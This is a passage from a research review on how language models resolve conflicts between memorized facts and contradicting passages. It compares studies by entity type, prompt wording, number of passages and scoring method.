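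Researchers usually address this by testing baseline recall and keeping only the facts that the model knows, as Paraselli and colleagues did when they compared birth years, countries and other attributes. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* filters facts too, but with multiple-choice questions. Some of these have only two options, so a model that knows nothing would pass half of those by guessing. Fewer lucky guesses get through when the model has to produce the answer itself.

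Even facts that pass a good filter can differ in how well the model knows them. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions into four groups by the strength of the model's memory. The stronger the memory, the more often the model kept its own answer, whether the passage stated the false answer directly or only implied it. So if a model knows places better than years, it can still keep its own answer more often for places after filtering.

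### Six relations in 31 models

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested the Pythia and GPT-2 families with 62,992 prompts about capitals. Capitals suited the test because the models named one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time, which left few other answers to interpret.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models and added five relations. The table gives the mean rate at which the models chose the memorized answer, and the correlation between this rate and model size. The last column shows how common the names of the countries, athletes, books or companies are in general text, on a logarithmic scale where each additional point means ten times as frequent.

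| Relation | Type of answer | Mean memorized rate | Correlation with model size | Frequency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | language | 0.58 | +0.43 | 3.68 |
| Capital of a country | location | 0.30 | +0.48 | 3.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | sport | 0.22 | +0.80 | 2.93 |
| Author of a book | person | 0.18 | +0.81 | 3.42 |
| Headquarters of a company | location | 0.07 | +0.77 | 3.02 |
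| Founder of a company | person | 0.07 | +0.81 | 2.93 |

Capitals and headquarters are both locations, but the models kept the original answer about four times as often for capitals. They also kept it more than twice as often for authors as for founders, although both are people. The rates follow the frequency of the subject more closely than the type of answer. Sport is the exception, perhaps because the 532 questions about athletes have only 33 different answers, which makes them easier to learn or guess.

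To find out how much of this comes from missing knowledge, Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the models for each fact without a false statement before it. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, so their near-zero rate of memorized authors when given a false statement doesn't show a preference for the prompt. Models with 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of capitals and of official languages, so these relations do test whether a model chooses the prompt's answer or the memorized one.

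Missing knowledge can't explain much of the gap between capitals and languages, because most of the models knew both. The gap may exist because a country's name often indicates its language, as with France and French, but seldom its capital. The estimate for languages also comes from only 193 prompts.

The correlations with model size fit the idea that recall matters. They are weakest for capitals and languages, which fairly small models already recall, and much stronger for the other four relations. Across all six relations, recall without a conflict rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest. So larger models keep more memorized answers partly because they have memorized more.

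Whether a model counts as knowing a fact also depends on the test. When Fouilhé and colleagues only compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a random wrong one, every model gave the correct answer the higher probability at least half the time in every relation. They take this as a sign that even small models tend to assign more probability to the truth on facts they can't produce. But guessing would also give 50%, so the models near that level may have learned nothing about the fact.

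Recall doesn't fully explain the rates, because they also changed with post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The Instruct versions of the Ministral-3 models gave the memorized capital 41 points more often than the base versions, but the memorized language only 10 points more often. In the Qwen3 family, post-training lowered the rate for languages by 32 points and left the rate for headquarters almost unchanged. The models probably didn't learn or forget so many capitals and languages at this stage, so it's more likely that post-training changed how they use memorized facts, and did so unevenly across relations.

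### How much familiarity explains

Pythia's training data, a collection of 210 million documents called the Pile, is public, so Yu and colleagues could check how often each country and city appeared in it. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model answered with the memorized capital. As model size increased, models began giving memorized capitals for frequently mentioned countries before they did so for rarer ones.

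Models were also less likely to adopt a common false city, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. The 2021 popularity test found the opposite for people, with famous names displacing the original answer more easily than obscure ones. A possible reason is that a model has learned that Beijing is the capital of China, which counts against its being the capital of Poland, whereas a famous person could be the answer to many questions. If so, a familiar substitute can make a model more or less likely to adopt the false answer, depending on what the model has learned about that substitute.

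Fouilhé and colleagues found that the frequency of a country's name had a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models. They used word frequencies in general text because the developers of most of these models haven't released the training data. The table compares the tenth of countries with the least common names to the tenth with the most common.

| Model | Memorized capital, rarest countries | Memorized capital, most common countries |
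|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 10.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-Base 4B | 2.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-Base 14B | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.4% | 9.3% |

The effect is absent in the largest Qwen3 models. The result for the post-trained 14B model is weak evidence, because with this wording the model almost never gave the memorized capital of any country. The base 14B model gave the memorized capital about a quarter of the time and still showed no effect.

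Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. The large models may have learned even rare capitals well, because Qwen3's developers reportedly trained it on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia. Or general word frequencies may be a poor guide to what was in Qwen3's training data. The 4B base model is evidence against the second explanation, because it was presumably trained on much the same text and the same frequencies predict its answers well. If the first explanation is right, matching names and years by frequency would do little to equalize how well a large, heavily trained model knows them.

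### The same facts in different words

The wording of the question can change the result more than any difference between the relations. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about the capital and varied only the text after it. Qwen3 14B chose the memorized capital in 0% of cases when asked a question in the usual format, 71% when completing a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is", and 95% when "Of course" was added before the same words.

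The model knew the same capitals each time, so a low rate of memorized answers doesn't show that it knew them poorly. Changing the wording also changed this rate a lot in other recent models, by as much as 90 points in Pythia 12B, but by at most about 16 points in GPT-2.

A question about a founder can't have quite the same wording as one about a capital or a year, so some of the difference between types of answer may come from the phrasing. A fairer test would use several wordings for each type and check whether the types still rank in the same order.

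Another test made the false statement true by adding "not", as in "The capital of Poland is not London". Pythia 12B then preferred the wrong city (here, London over Warsaw) in 9% of cases, down from 51%. The smallest Pythia model did so in 97% of cases, compared with 96% before. It seems to have favored whichever city the prompt mentioned, with or without the "not", so its low rate of memorized capitals is poor evidence that it relies on what the context means.

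Irrelevant text also had large effects. When a paragraph about plant cells separated the false statement from the question, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B and fell by 39 percentage points in the 3B base model of Ministral-3.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that produce the memorized capital. Attention heads are small units that move information between the words of a prompt. In Pythia 1.4B, changing the strength of a single head raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88% and cut memorized answers to 4%. The head's weights seemed to promote geographical information specifically, so models might use different components to recall places and years. But the effect didn't transfer reliably to other tasks. Later work summarized by Fouilhé and colleagues found that heads can switch between promoting the stored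 answer and the one in the prompt.

### Measuring how far a passage moves a model

The memorization ratio only counts final answers. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, propose two scores that use the probabilities of all possible answers instead. The persuasion score measures how much a passage c changes the model's answers to a question q(e) about an entity e:

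ψ(c, q(e)) = Σₐ p(a | c, q(e)) · log [ p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e)) ]

Here p(a | c, q(e)) is the probability of answer a when the passage c comes before the question, and p(a | q(e)) is the probability of that answer when no particular passage is given. A score of 0 means the passage did not change the model's answer probabilities.

The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many passages, weighted by the probability p(c) of each passage:

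χ(q(e)) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q(e))

A high value means that passages easily change the model's answers to this question about this entity.

These scores measure changes in probability even when the final answer stays the same. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 90% for 1917 and 10% for 1923, then reads a passage that gives 1923. If the probability of 1917 falls to 89%, the persuasion score is about 0.0005. If it falls to 55%, the score is about 0.41. The model still answers 1917 in both cases, so the memorization ratio counts them the same, even though a slightly stronger passage might have changed the answer in the second.

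Du and colleagues also calculated the memorization ratio separately for each entity. They point out that a ratio near 0 may mean only that the model never learned the answer, and that susceptibility scores can differ among such cases.

The scores don't replace a test of baseline recall, however. Suppose one model gives 1917 a probability of 99% and 1923 the remaining 1%, while another gives 1% to each of 100 years, including 1923. A passage then raises 1923 to 99% in both models. The remaining 1% goes to 1917 in the first model and is spread over the other years in the second. The persuasion score is 4.5 in both cases. It measures the size of the change, but doesn't show whether the passage replaced an answer the model already favored or supplied one it didn't have.

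Du and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity by comparing real entities with ones GPT-4 had invented, across 122 relations. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to the passage for 73 of the 122 open questions. Susceptibility also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Susceptibility was low for very familiar entities but ranged from low to high for unfamiliar ones, so familiarity seems to limit how much a passage can change the model's answer without fully determining the size of the change.

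Their calculation may be less reliable for dates. To save computing time, they used only the probabilities of the next token, and they note that this is unreliable when two answers begin with the same token. If a model's first token for both 1917 and 1923 is "19", a switch from one year to the other would hardly affect the score. Two names are less likely to share a first token, so names could appear more susceptible than years only because of how the score is calculated.

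### Facts that change and facts that don't

If a passage gives a different club for someone, it may be an update, but a different birth date can't be. Whether a fact can change is related to the type of answer, since most dates in encyclopedias record past events, while many names belong to current officeholders, employers or clubs. If models were more likely to keep their original answer for fixed facts, that alone could make them appear to resist changed dates. But in the experiment by Paraselli and colleagues, models replaced birth years, which are fixed, more readily than almost anything else.

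*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models treat fixed and changeable facts differently. It used 2,381 fixed facts, such as birthplaces and parents, and 2,350 facts that had changed in 2025, such as sports teams and official positions. Another model wrote a true and a false passage for each fact. The eight tested models were prompted to judge for themselves whether to trust the passage. A model that makes this distinction should reject a false birthplace for the baseball player Juan Soto, but accept his move to the New York Mets, which happened after the model's training ended.

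The models accepted most false claims about both fixed and changing facts. When given a false passage, Qwen3 8B gave the false answer for 87% of the fixed facts and 86% of the changing ones. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B did so for 58% and 61%.

Wallat and colleagues' breakdown shows that, in some models, knowing the answer beforehand had a large effect on whether the model accepted the passage, although they write that it had little or no effect. The table gives the percentage of replies that repeated the false answer, split by whether the model had answered correctly without a passage.

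| Model | Fixed, known | Fixed, not known | Changing, known | Changing, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 64.3 | 82.8 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 84.7 | 95.4 | 88.9 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.6 | 94.4 | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 91.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.2 | 74.5 | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.0 | 93.8 | 76.7 | 85.5 |
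| GPT-OSS 120B | 43.0 | 77.4 | 57.2 | 61.0 |

GPT-OSS 120B repeated the false answer for 77% of the fixed facts it didn't know and 43% of those it did. The overall figure of 58% is an average of the two, so it depends on the share of facts the model knew.

The averages also hide a difference between facts the models knew and facts they didn't. Among known facts, every model accepted false passages less often for fixed facts than for changing ones, though in two models the gap was less than a point. Among unknown facts, the difference went the other way. This could mean that models resist false passages about fixed facts slightly more, provided they know those facts. But without a passage, they got about a tenth of the changing facts right, or fewer, and Wallat and colleagues suspect that these correct answers came from guesses or from changes announced in advance. The models may therefore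 have known the changing facts less firmly, which could produce the same gap.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they make limited use of whether a fact can change. They used it to resolve the conflict in at most 1.3% of cases for fixed facts and in 3% to 36% for changed ones. In a closer look at GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning about fixed facts, the model mentioned whether the fact could change in 79% of cases but used this to decide in only 3.5%.

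Adding the current date to the prompt and asking the models to consider whether the answer changes over time helped only with changed facts. GPT-OSS 120B accepted true updates more often, and its correct answers rose from 64% to 75%. But it also accepted more false claims about changing facts, 74% instead of 61%, and was no better at rejecting false claims about fixed ones. The instruction seems to have made the model more likely to accept updates, whether or not they were true.

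### Two datasets with opposite results

Two earlier studies disagree about whether facts that change over time are easier to overwrite. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found in *MuLan* that they are. They tested only facts that each model answered correctly and with high confidence, and introduced a false answer with the words "Imagine that". Falcon, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the false answer for 61% of changing facts and 45% of fixed facts that have a single answer. Four of the other five models showed the same pattern, which also held among frequently mentioned entities.

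Fierro and colleagues also found that models internally represent the distinction between changing and fixed relations. A simple classifier given a model's internal state could tell the two apart with roughly 75% to 90% accuracy, even for relations it hadn't been trained on. A classifier given only the words of the questions reached 60% to 64%. The failures that Wallat and colleagues observed may therefore occur because the models don't use this information, rather than because they lack it.

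Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, studied facts that change over time or depend on point of view. Using a persuasion score based on Du and colleagues' score, they found that passages influenced models less on changing facts. A later account of the work, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), describes changeability as a better predictor of resistance than popularity.

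In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results and then applied each study's method to the other's questions. The table shows the share of Llama 2 Chat's replies that gave the passage's answer under each method.

| Questions | Method | Fixed facts | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA | DynamicQA | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| DynamicQA | MuLan | 44.3% | 26.6% |
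| MuLan | DynamicQA | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| MuLan | MuLan | 38.7% | 52.4% |

For this model, the direction of the difference depends on the questions, not the method. MuLan's result held under both methods for all the models tested. DynamicQA's result was less consistent because one of four models showed almost no difference under MuLan's method.

The way DynamicQA sorts its questions may explain much of this. It counts a fact as changing if Wikipedia editors have altered it often enough, and 1,369 of its 2,495 changing facts had just one more edit than the fixed ones. An edit can be a correction or a new wording, so some "changing" facts, such as who directed a particular film, can't change. MuLan instead classifies whole relations as fixed or changing.

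Models sticking to their own answers also explains only a small part of the lower rate for changing facts in DynamicQA. Llama 2 Chat adopted the passage's answer 15 points less often for changing facts than for fixed ones, but repeated its earlier answer only 4 points more often. The other 11 points are replies counted as neither. Some may give the earlier answer in different words, but in others the model may have had trouble finding the answer in the passage.

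Dey and colleagues also tested three sizes of Gemma 3 on MuLan. The 4B model adopted the false answer more often for changing facts than for unchanging ones (47% against 38%). They report the opposite pattern for the 1B and 12B models, but those gaps are 0.7 and 0.1 points and are better read as no difference. They conclude that whether a passage can reliably correct an outdated fact is still an open question.

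Even MuLan's more consistent result may reflect the type of answer rather than whether the fact can change. Its fixed and changing facts come from different relations, which have different kinds of answers, and Fierro and colleagues note this as a possible confound. Separating the two would require comparing fixed and changing facts that a model knows equally well and that have the same type of answer, such as the city where a person was born and the city where they live now.

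## How much do instructions and the number of passages change the result?

The same model can follow a false passage almost every time under one instruction and hardly ever under another. At either extreme, it responds the same way to nearly all questions, so the results can show little difference between names, places and dates.

### One false sentence leaves little room for a difference

Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, each accompanied by a single false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence on all but four questions (99%), and GPT-5.5 on all but seven (98%).

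Claude didn't follow the sentence in only four cases, which is too few to compare entity types. Even if half the questions had been about dates and all four cases had been among them, Claude would still have followed the sentence on 98% of the date questions and 100% of the others.

A tiny gap like this doesn't show that a model treats the types alike. As a simple illustration, suppose the probability that a model follows the passage is

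P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x measures how strongly the passage outweighs the stored answer. Suppose also that x is always one unit lower for dates than for names. With x at 4.5 for names and 3.5 for dates, the model follows the passage 98.9% and 97.1% of the time, a gap of less than two points. If another prompt lowers both values by 4, the rates become 62% and 38%, a gap of about 24 points. The underlying difference between names and dates is the same in both cases.

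### Asking again after the model has answered

A second test by Jeripity Venkata used a conversation that began with the question and the model's own earlier answer. The next message contained the words "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again. The table shows how often models followed the false sentence in each test. It compares the third of questions about the least popular subjects with the third about the most popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

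| Model | Sentence only: least popular | Sentence only: most popular | After own answer: least popular | After own answer: most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

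Overall, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 85% of the time after stating their own answer. The gap between popular and obscure subjects, which had been about one point for both models, grew to almost 24 points. Similarly, a difference between types of answer could be missed in the first test but appear in the second. The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its table gives that rate for the least popular subjects.

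Jeripity Venkata attributes the change to the model having given its answer in its own turn of the conversation. In another version, a single message included a reminder of the model's earlier answer, and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. But that message left out the announcement that a new source disagreed, so the announcement may explain part of the change. A test with the announcement and no earlier answer would help separate the two effects.

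A lower following rate also doesn't always mean a model kept its own answer. DeepSeek followed the false sentence 53% of the time in the conversation, but about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer, so it kept its own only about 21% of the time.

Without any passage, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly, Claude 52% and DeepSeek 40%, so the gap between popular and obscure subjects partly reflects which facts the models knew.

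### Telling the model which source to use

Jeripity Venkata then gave the models 100 of the questions with two instructions. One was to use only the document, which was the same false sentence as before. The other was to use their own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

| Model | Followed the document when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use own knowledge | Same, as a share of all replies |
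|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% | 63% |

The last column adds up the paper's results for each popularity group. These totals match the published rates of 6% to 71% only if those rates exclude replies that gave neither answer. In that case, about half of Gemini's replies and a third of Claude's gave neither. According to the paper's text, Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time, but that would be only about 61 of its 100 replies. Many of the other replies probably came from questions Claude couldn't answer, since a model that ignores a false document still has to know the right answer.

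A high following rate is poor evidence that a model can't use its stored knowledge. Gemini followed the false sentence 96% of the time after stating its own answer, but only 6% of the time when told to rely on its own knowledge.

The three closed models' rates are close to 100% under one instruction and close to zero under the other, so types are hard to compare. They are easier to compare for Llama and DeepSeek under the second instruction. Llama followed the document for 56% of the least popular subjects and 27% of the most popular.

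Less extreme instructions also have large effects. *FutureBench* compared two prompts. The first asked models to use both sources and give the answer they believed correct, and the second asked them to check the passage first. For events before the models' training cutoffs, the second prompt raised the rate at which they adopted false answers from 34% to 87% in o4-mini and from 43% to 75% in GPT-5.1.

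This is probably because the checking prompt also told models to base their answer primarily on the passage. A passage can pass the check by being relevant and coherent even if its central claim is false. To separate the two instructions, the researchers tested further prompts on 902 questions about events after the cutoffs. The table gives the percentage of false answers the models adopted.

| Prompt | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1-Mini | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini |
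|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use both sources | 95.1 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 82.3 |
| Prefer the passage, no check | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Check, with the passage as primary | 92.2 | 79.2 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Weigh both, prefer own knowledge | 94.6 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 69.0 |

Telling models to prefer the passage almost erased the differences between them. Their rates spanned about 13 points under the first prompt and less than one point under the second. The same instruction could also hide differences between types of answer. Because the prompts differ in wording as well as in the source they favor, the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of each instruction.

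The checking prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on the older events when the passage was true, from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge, recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt. With this prompt, accuracy with true passages stayed within one percentage point of its level under the first prompt.

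*Choosing a Side is not Enough* tests five models, including GPT-5.4 and a newer Claude model, Sonnet 5. On questions that all five could answer, the models still chose the document's answer in most cases, except on a dataset of openly counterfactual claims. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the other three. The researchers' own questions cover health, psychology and economics, so they provide little evidence about names and dates.

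### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun and colleagues kept the conflicts the same and varied the task. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The first and last rows use F1, a score that gives partial credit, and the middle rows give the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Passage agrees with the model | Plausible contradiction | Absurd contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
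| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer only from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer only from own knowledge | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Use both, and give both answers if they differ | 89.9 | 62.7 | 61.1 |

The contradictions did not lower the model's score when it only had to copy a sentence, but they did in the other tasks, whichever source it was supposed to use. A study in which models copy an answer might therefore find no resistance to changed dates or names, even if the same models would resist them in a task that draws on stored knowledge.

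As mentioned earlier, GPT-5.2 scored 33.7% when it had to ignore plausible passages. This seems to conflict with GPT-5.5 giving false answers 6% of the time under a similar instruction. But Jeripity Venkata used a single sentence and an explicit warning about errors, whereas Sun and colleagues used realistic passages and offered the passage's answer as one of four options. Sun and colleagues also chose questions with more than one acceptable answer. To find out what a model believed, they asked it whether each answer was correct and kept the question if it consistently accepted only one. A model can accept an answer it couldn't recall unaided, so some of these beliefs may have been weak.

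More forceful wording did not reliably improve scores. Sun and colleagues compared asking a model to "Try to answer based on" a source with telling it that it "MUST strictly and exclusively use" the source. With the stricter wording, Mistral-7B's average score across the tasks rose from 45.7 to 49.5, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8.

Repetition had a clearer effect. In another task, models received one passage that agreed with their belief and one that plausibly contradicted it, and had to report both answers. Among the replies that failed to do so, 37% gave only the answer the model believed and 23% gave only the contradicting one. When the researchers repeated the contradicting passage several times, without adding new evidence, the first share fell to 15% and the second rose to 48%.

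The task also affects models that grade other models' replies. A grader has to accept the answer researchers marked correct, even if it contradicts what the grader has learned. Sun and colleagues found that, on 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a reply that matched the reference answer because the reply also repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on a tooth. Experiments that use a model to count substitute answers could undercount them for the same reason.

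### Worked examples and a speaker called Bob

Prompts had already produced large changes in GPT-3's answers. In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) used the 2021 method of replacing the answer in a passage with another entity of the same type. They tested 21,188 Natural Questions items that GPT-3 had answered correctly without a passage. GPT-3 gave the substitute answer 85.4% of the time, the original 4.5% and another answer 10.2%, for a memorization ratio of 5%. On SQuAD, the ratio was just under 8%.

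But each prompt also contained 16 worked examples in which the correct reply was the substitute answer from an altered passage. These examples showed GPT-3 what to do, much as training on altered passages had done for T5. The result therefore shows that GPT-3 could follow false passages after seeing examples, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do without them.

Si and colleagues compare GPT-3 with the T5 model of 2021, for which they list 33% substitute answers and 47% other answers. Chen's thesis lists 47% substitute answers and 33% other answers, and only these figures fit the published memorization ratio of about 30%. GPT-3 still followed the passage far more often than T5, with 85% substitute answers compared with 47%.

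Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, measured the effects of examples and wording separately. They tested a later version, GPT-3.5, on Natural Questions items it could answer without a passage. One prompt presents the passage as a statement by a man called Bob, then asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table gives the memorization ratio for each prompt.

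| Prompt | No examples | Examples with true passages | Examples with altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Question adds "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Instruction to read the passage | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Passage attributed to Bob | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob and an instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The ratio for one model and one type of conflict ranged from 3% to 53%. Ordinary examples raised it, perhaps because a model can answer them from memory. Examples with altered passages, which a model can't answer from memory, lowered the ratio more than any change of wording did.

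Attributing the passage to Bob also changes the meaning of the question. One altered passage replaces Lady Gaga, the actual performer at the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, with Bosco. If Bob says it was Bosco, "Bosco" is the right answer to a question about Bob's opinion, whatever the model has stored about the show. A low ratio with this prompt therefore doesn't mean the model would accept the passage as true.

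The result also depends on how replies are scored. Zhou and colleagues counted any reply that contained the substitute answer, which gave 59% for the plain prompt without examples, but only 6.2% of the replies matched the expected answer exactly. Under the strict 2021 scoring, many of the rest would have counted as other answers.

### Readers that receive many passages

Many systems supply several passages per question. Chen and colleagues found that reader models trained on a hundred passages reverted to the original answer less often than those trained on one. They also varied the number of passages separately in training and at test time to isolate the source of the effect.

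| Passages per question in training | Passages per question at test time | Ratio, Natural Questions | Ratio, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Most of the drop in original answers came from training with more passages. A reader trained on a hundred passages per question rarely gave the original answer on Natural Questions, even when it received only one passage at test time. But with more passages in training, at least one was also more likely to contain the answer, so the effect of the number of passages can't be separated from that of retrieval quality in the table. Each row also covers a somewhat different set of questions, because the researchers kept only those that the reader had answered correctly before the change.

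The model gave the original answer much more often when Chen and colleagues changed only some of the passages. On Natural Questions, an average of 16.7 of the hundred passages mentioned the answer. With a random half of these changed, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%.

They conclude that the reader uses its stored knowledge to break ties between passages. But on Natural Questions, the ratio fell only from 71% to 62% for answers that had not appeared in fine-tuning. The drop should have been much larger if memorized fine-tuning answers were the main cause of the preference. Knowledge from earlier training could explain the remaining preference, as could the edits, which may have made the altered passages read less naturally than the untouched ones.

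Which passages were altered mattered more than how many. Altering a random quarter of the passages that mentioned the answer changed the reader model's reply in 8% of cases. Altering the quarter ranked highest by either the retriever's scores or the reader's attention changed it in about 30%.

Si and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues all replaced answers with others of the same type, so they could have compared changed years with changed names and places. All three published only combined results, as did Jeripity Venkata and Sun and colleagues, and the main results of *FutureBench* are also combined. Of these experiments, the one that altered half the passages would suit a comparison by type especially well, because the reader often gave the original answer and often gave the substitute. When every passage was altered, the reader gave the original answer to only 2.4%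 of the Natural Questions items, so a comparison would depend on very few replies.

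## How should a difference between entity types be interpreted?

Results can differ between years and names even if a model resists changes to both equally. The difference can come from how researchers count replies or how they decide whether a reply matches an answer. Before concluding that models do or don't resist changed years, a reader should check both methods, and whether the same difference appears when the passage doesn't contradict the model's own answer.

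### What the rate leaves out

In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions about years and 100 about names, each with an altered passage.

| Illustrative example | Years | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 30 | 30 |
| Substitute answers | 10 | 60 |
| Other answers | 60 | 10 |
| Memorization ratio | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Context-following rate | 10% | 60% |

The model gave the original answer 30 times for each type, but its memorization ratio was more than twice as high for years because it rarely adopted a false year. It usually replied with neither the original answer nor the false year. Someone who saw only the ratio would conclude that models resist changed years, and someone who saw only the share of original answers would conclude that the type makes no difference.

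Jeripity Venkata checked how much the results depended on the treatment of other answers by analysing the same replies in four ways: leaving the other answers out, treating them as a separate outcome, counting them as resistance, and counting them as following the passage. In four of the five models he tested, the link between a subject's popularity and resistance held under all four treatments. In Gemini, it was no longer statistically significant under two of them. In the invented example, counting other answers as resistance gives resistance rates of 90% for years and 40% for names, while counting them as following the passage gives 30% for both.

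The ratio is especially unreliable when few replies enter it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, which tested facts that had changed over time, reports separate counts for newer answers, outdated answers, other entities, replies that name no entity, and empty replies. With the standard prompt, the smallest Qwen model gave the newer answer 3% of the time and never gave the outdated one. With a date in front of the prompt, it gave the newer answer 6% of the time and the outdated one 9%. The ratio of outdated answers to newer and outdated answers combined would rise from 0% to 60%, but it would be based on only 3% of replies in the first case and 15% in the second.

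### Dates have formats and names have aliases

Some answers counted as "other" are correct answers in a different form, and how often a scoring program fails to recognize them depends on the entity type. *PEDANTS* (2024) describes a program that checks whether two answers mean the same thing. It agreed with human judges in 90% of cases involving different names for an entity, but in only 75% of cases involving numerical information. Among 30 of its numerical errors, more than 80% came from date formats, such as failing to match "Feb, 2018" with "02/2018". In a conflict experiment, a program like this would wrongly count more dates than names as "other".

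Plain numbers can also be hard to score by exact match. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) lists different units, approximate quantities, percentages and spelled-out numbers among the problem cases.

For names, researchers can add known aliases to the accepted answers. *What's in a Name?* (2021) reports a manual check of about 50 examples from each of three datasets, all of them answers that matched only after aliases were added. At least 47 were correct in each dataset. Aliases don't help with date formats, so adding them without also converting dates to a common format makes the scoring more accurate for names only, which could create an apparent difference between the types or hide a real one.

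Jeripity Venkata's matching rule would be a poor choice for comparing entity types. It requires a matching string of at least six characters, and he notes that it can miss short surnames. It would also miss place names such as Japan and Paris, and every four-digit year, so an experiment on years would count both "1917" and "1923" as other answers. This probably did little harm in his own experiment, where most questions were about creative works.

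A more lenient rule accepts any reply that contains the answer. This solves one problem described in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), where exact match rejects "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" because the expected answer is just "1995". But a reply such as "The passage says 1923, but it was 1917" contains both answers, so it would match either one, and a simple substring search will find "42" inside "1942". Whichever rule researchers choose, they should check a sample of replies by hand for each entity type.

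### When another model does the scoring

Researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether a reply matches the expected answer. This avoids most problems with formats, but the judge may have learned the original answer too.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a reply to grade. They had replaced the correct reference with a wrong answer, so a reply that matched the wrong reference should have been marked correct. On questions from Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of these replies when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type, and 71.2% when it was plausible. With random references, GPT-4.1 accepted 50.3% and GPT-5 accepted 98.7%. In one case, the reference and the reply both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the judge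 marked the reply wrong because the real answer is Shere Khan.

A judge like this could greatly inflate a memorization ratio. Suppose it scored the names in the invented example and recognized all 30 original answers but only 26.8% of the 60 substitute answers, or about 16. The ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.65. The real effect might be smaller, because sorting replies into three groups is a different task from marking them right or wrong.

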